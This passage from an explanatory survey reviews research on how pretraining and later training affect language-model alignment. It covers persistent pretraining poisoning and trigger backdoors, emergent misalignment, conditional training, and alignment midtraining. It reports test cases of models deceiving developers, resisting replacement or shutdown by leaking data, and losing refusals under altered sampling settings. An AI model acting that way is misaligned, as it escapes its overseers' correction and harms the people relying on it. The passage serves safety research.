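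If this continued at larger scales, bigger models would be harder to make permanently safe. But larger models tend to learn everything from fewer examples, including bad behaviour, so a steeper drop may not be a return to pretraining behaviour. Training on material unrelated to safety is a better test, because it doesn't teach the bad behaviour directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions and Python code, and found no return to pretraining behaviour. The models generally stayed as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining mix. The evidence on harmless training is still mixed, because Llama did lose refusals after learning to summarise.

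### What survives from poisoned data

In most of these experiments, researchers could only guess which pretraining texts had produced a behaviour. Data-poisoning studies avoid this problem because researchers plant the texts themselves and can compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Many create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a specific trigger phrase.

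Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
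| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe replies |

The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, and without the trigger, these models wrote as fluently as clean ones. Post-training data presumably never contained the trigger, so it gave the models no training against the planted response. But the harmful requests resembled ones that safety training covers, which would explain why compliance with them disappeared. The models may also have been too weak to learn that behaviour; with the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text. An earlier study by Hubinger and others found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers had planted those by fine-tuning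 after pretraining.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how the amount of poison needed grows with model size. They pretrained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, giving larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish behaviour, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

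This result seems to contradict the idea that large datasets crowd out small ones. A backdoor probably isn't crowded out because ordinary text doesn't include its trigger, so the model can learn what follows the trigger without getting worse at predicting anything else. Preferences about how to answer common questions are easier to crowd out, because pretraining contains plenty of text that answers similar questions differently.

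Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text. The behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. Behaviour learned from rare pretraining examples can therefore fade, but post-training may not be the cause.

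### Bad characters left over from pretraining?

In 2025, Betley and others reported that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated topics, including giving malicious advice and arguing for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented insecure code as educational. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment scores fell in all four.

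One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, including villains, and post-training only makes the helpful assistant the usual one. Narrow training on bad answers then makes another character more likely to appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this with a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. The feature weakened again as further training made the model behave well.

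Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to open questions on other topics 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same subjects. Strengthening a single feature in a Gemma 3 27B model trained on good advice produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the models tested. Weakening a feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in some models.

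The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, though it might be expected to if such stories had created the bad characters. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did cause it. Perhaps the answers teach a model that the assistant is a villain, whereas the stories only teach it how villains talk. The documents also came from a substitute collection, because the models' actual pretraining data are secret.

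*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the base model influences the outcome. A pretrained model's internal activity on a question helped predict how misaligned the answer would be after narrow training. The instruction-tuned model's activity also helped predict this, so the result doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

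Another explanation, given in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training erodes safety training, which wouldn't require a hidden character. A third is that the model simply learns to give harmful answers in general because the examples are all harmful. The comparison with good advice shows that not all narrow training has this effect, but it fits all three explanations. A model that had only learned to write fiction or recognise manipulation would also have features for villainy, so finding them doesn't show that preference learning failed.

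### When is rare enough?

For many purposes, developers don't need to remove a behaviour completely. A model that can represent insults can help moderate a forum, and one that can represent how frauds work can be used to warn people about them. If a customer-service assistant is rude once in a million replies, its owner can probably accept that. At ten million replies a day, that rate produces about ten rude replies daily. Ten failures a day would matter much more if each one could cause serious harm.

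A low average rate of unwanted behaviour is also a poor guide to how often a model will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. The Llama chat model almost never complied with harmful requests in ordinary tests, but it gave harmful responses to more than half of them when only the settings for sampling tokens were changed. A company that runs a model itself can add other checks, such as a separate classifier for its outputs. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce those checks, and anyone with the weights can use a short training run to bring back a behaviour that survives inside the network. Filtering the pretraining data is one way to keep the model from learning the behaviour at all.

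Backdoors show how misleading a measured rate of unwanted behaviour can be. The poisoned models wrote normally on the kinds of prompts a tester would think to try, but some wrote gibberish every time the trigger appeared.

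## Should preferences enter the first stage as well?

Preference learning often leaves unwanted behaviour in the network, so developers might do better to stop the model from learning it in pretraining. Deleting examples of that behaviour from the data would also remove what the model could learn about the world from them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for ways to keep such text in the data without teaching the model to imitate it.

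### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues pretrained small models with the same architecture as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens each. In place of human preferences, they used automatic scorers to rate every sentence or line of code. One scorer estimated how toxic a sentence was, another counted personal details such as email addresses, and a third counted violations of Python's standard style guide. The experiments therefore cover three narrow faults, not the overall quality of a response.

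The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives, which differ in how they treat low-scoring text.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Leaves out the document and repeats others to fill the gap | Few faults, but the largest loss of ability on two of three tasks |
| Conditional training | Keeps the text and labels it "bad" | Best balance of few faults and little lost ability |
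| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement for toxicity, small for the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss | Small improvement, with a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but relative to the score the model expected | About the same as reward-weighted regression |

Conditional training puts a "good" label before every sentence that scores above a threshold and a "bad" label before every other sentence. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual. To use the finished model, a developer starts the text with the "good" label.

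Suppose 30% of the sentences that open with a certain phrase end in an insult. An ordinary model will complete the phrase with an insult about 30% of the time. In the labelled data, every insult follows the "bad" label, so a model that has learned what the labels mean will rarely write one after "good". It still trains on the insulting sentences and learns whatever else they contain.

In terms of probabilities, the developer samples from

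p(text | good) = p(text) × p(good | text) / p(good)

RLHF has the same target when β is 1 and the score is the log probability that a text is good, so in theory the two methods can produce the same distribution.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model was slightly better than one pretrained the ordinary way at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at programming problems. Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT search for prompts that would provoke bad text. After ten rounds, conditional training still beat ordinary pretraining by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal details. But every method's scores got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

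### Was it the timing or the number of labels?

To compare this with the usual order of stages, the researchers pretrained models normally on 50% or 90% of the tokens and used labelled text for the rest. On personal details, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The model with labels throughout did as badly after ten rounds of searching for bad prompts as a fine-tuned model did after one.

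Korbak and colleagues concluded that a model should learn good behaviour from the start, instead of learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. But the models that saw labels earlier also saw more of them. Separating the effects of timing and quantity would require giving models the same number of labels at different times. On the other hand, a tenth of training is already a large share for fine-tuning. Two other projects of the time used between 0.1% and 1.6%, and in these experiments the gap between models that saw labels earlier and later grew as fine-tuning's share fell.

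The comparison was also with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse. These are 2023 results from models that were small even then, and they don't show how conditional training would compare with a current preference-learning pipeline.

Scoring all the text adds little compute to pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 described good results on toxicity with only a fraction of the data labeled. However, Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from their base models, so a developer who used one to label pretraining text could spread values nobody chose to a new model.

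### Removing text and rewriting it

Filtering makes most sense when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. Two 2025 projects, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and others and work by Chen and others at Anthropic, filtered out text about dangerous technical subjects such as biological weapons. *Alignment Pretraining* cites both as evidence that thorough filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen topic. Ignorance should also be harder to reverse than a refusal, because anyone trying to reverse it has to supply the missing knowledge.

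Developers can also rewrite harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and others paraphrased it to put it in a better context. The model is still trained on text about the subject, but in a form that developers are happier for it to imitate.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced another option in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Developers can confine knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules of the network and switch those modules on or off. One pretraining run could then serve both a trusted laboratory and the public.

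### Does a model act like the AIs it has read about?

Pretraining text includes a lot about AI itself, from science fiction to research on systems that deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and others tested whether this affects how an assistant behaves. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first had ordinary data. For the second, they removed most text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which came to 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic stories, articles and lectures, making up about 1% of the data, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices chose well (for the third model) or badly (for the fourth).

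Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
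| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that existing web text makes models misaligned. Adding good examples clearly had a large effect. The 9% partly reflects direct coverage, since the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents on each of those questions. The 6% is more convincing because the synthetic documents didn't cover the questions used to measure it.

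All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On the covered questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding those documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the researchers added them, and filtering lowered it by about 1 point. But the fine-tuning data contained little about deception or seeking power, so a developer who trained against those directly might have removed much of the difference between the models.

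OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a stronger model, similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, but no safety training.

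On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than before. In conversation tests, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In agent tests, all three had similar average scores. The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents and more like real use.

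### When unwanted text helps

In one of OpenAI's conversation tests, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on badly behaved AIs surprisingly did better than the one trained on well-behaved ones. Similarly, in *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was the worst of the four before fine-tuning, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model.

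*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) had already found that some toxic text in pretraining made a model easier to correct later. If a model has learned to distinguish insults clearly from other text, later training has something specific to suppress. OpenAI hypothesizes that its own result may have a related cause. Both sets of documents may have made alignment failures more noticeable to the model, so that it learned good behaviour from fewer examples.

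These findings favour labelling or rewriting bad text over deleting it, at least when the concern is how a model behaves. They are a weaker argument for keeping dangerous instructions, because an assistant has to recognise insults to avoid giving them but can decline to help with a weapon without knowing how to build it.

### Teaching intended values between the stages

Developers can add text about good behaviour without repeating pretraining. Tice and others trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. After fine-tuning, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, which had about ten times as many of them.

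Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this stage to teach the reasons behind a developer's rules. In their simplest example, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents about an assistant's values. In the first copy's documents, the assistant preferred certain cheeses because they were affordable, and in the second copy's, because they were American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted either reason, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised from.

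They also tested models as email agents at a company. The agent found out that it might be replaced and could try to prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential data. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations with written-out reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%. However, when the researchers used much more of this fine-tuning data, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining. In that case, the main benefit of midtraining was achieving a similar result with about a tenth as many conversations.

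Some models trained on rules without explanations reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. For Qwen2.5, adding the reasons behind each rule cut this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length cut it only to 12%.

*Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports much the same result from training the company's assistant, Claude. Training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test made blackmail rarer in that test but didn't improve results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it intends Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs did improve alignment, although this material looked nothing like the tests.

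Later training can weaken these effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used 3,000 documents to teach a model compassion towards animals. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for instruction tuning, but further instruction tuning on unrelated material reduced the improvement.

### How little it takes to override midtraining

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models to do the task, using 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. In cases where the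 principles disagreed, the version of the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. Although midtraining had used 190 million tokens, the charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

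The result is less strange if one thinks of midtraining as a prior. Examples that fit both principles provide no evidence about which one is right, so all the evidence comes from the 164 others. Suppose midtraining sets the odds at a million to one in favour of the charter, and each conflicting example is ten times as likely under the profit rule. Six such examples would bring the odds to even.

In human preference data, 2% of examples could easily favour the same wrong motive, such as pleasing the user. Random mistakes may do less harm because they don't all favour the same motive. But when Baines and colleagues used 10% of examples for each principle, both the charter model and the profit model followed their own principle less reliably.

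In conversation, the charter model described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. The effect of midtraining also depended on the type of later training. In a Gemma 4 model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written-out reasoning.

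In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. These gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses but didn't show a dispatcher applying them. That is a problem for the most ambitious use of midtraining, teaching conduct for situations that developers can't demonstrate.

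Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once per condition, in a simple invented setting, and they expect AI companies to have better methods. They also note that the benefits Anthropic found could last through later reinforcement learning. Midtraining seems to work best when the later examples are consistent with it and cover most of what it teaches.

### What happens when preferences change?

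Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips. Commercial models need far more. A developer who later wants to filter the data differently has to repeat the pretraining run and every later stage built on it. Gans's result that a policy tuned to one goal can do worse when goals vary applies here too, and preferences in the first stage take the most computing to replace.

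*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, an Alignment Forum discussion of Korbak and colleagues' work, suggests a compromise in which developers would try out preferences by fine-tuning and use them in pretraining only after testing the reward model thoroughly. This suits preferences that are unlikely to change, such as keeping private addresses out of a model's output, but is much less suited to preferences about the tone or length of answers.

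Conditional training is more flexible than filtering because the developer chooses the label when using the model. A team building a toxicity detector could use the "bad" label to generate plenty of examples. Anyone else who controls the start of the text could do the same, so the method offers little protection once the weights are public. A new definition of "good" would also require new labels and more training.

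Adding documents after pretraining avoids most of this cost. The weakness Baines and colleagues found also helps here, because a developer who changes their mind may need only a few examples to override the old values.

### Using preferences to correct the predictor

All these methods use judgments about what a model should do. People can also judge whether a prediction is realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgments to repair a dynamics model like the one in ReQueST. An agent that plans with a faulty dynamics model may exploit the faults, for example by planning a shortcut through a maze wall.

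In their method, a person sees two imagined clips and picks the more realistic one. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, but the score of a clip σ is its log probability under the dynamics model:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log p(next state | state, action)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to stopping at it. The formula then predicts a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third, that a person will pick the clip that shows stopping. If the person picks it, training makes stopping more likely and passing through less likely.

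The wording of the question matters because a person who is asked which clip shows the better performance might choose the one where the agent passes through the wall and reaches the exit sooner. That choice would reward the model's error. Asking only which clip is more realistic avoids this, and it also keeps the person's goals out of the dynamics model.

Comparisons are an inefficient way to learn an environment from scratch. In small puzzles, it took about a million of them to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded moves. Repairing a pretrained model takes far fewer. RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects comparisons mostly in situations where the copies disagree. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the clips started from random positions. In Sokoban, a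 box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while comparisons from random starting points made it worse.

No people took part in these tests. A program with access to the true outcome of each move picked the prediction closer to it, and so could correct errors that a person might not see. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct only obvious errors, such as objects that vanish or pass through one another. A person would still miss a cliff that the model shows as solid floor, and RENEW might not even select that prediction for review if all the copies had learned the same mistake.
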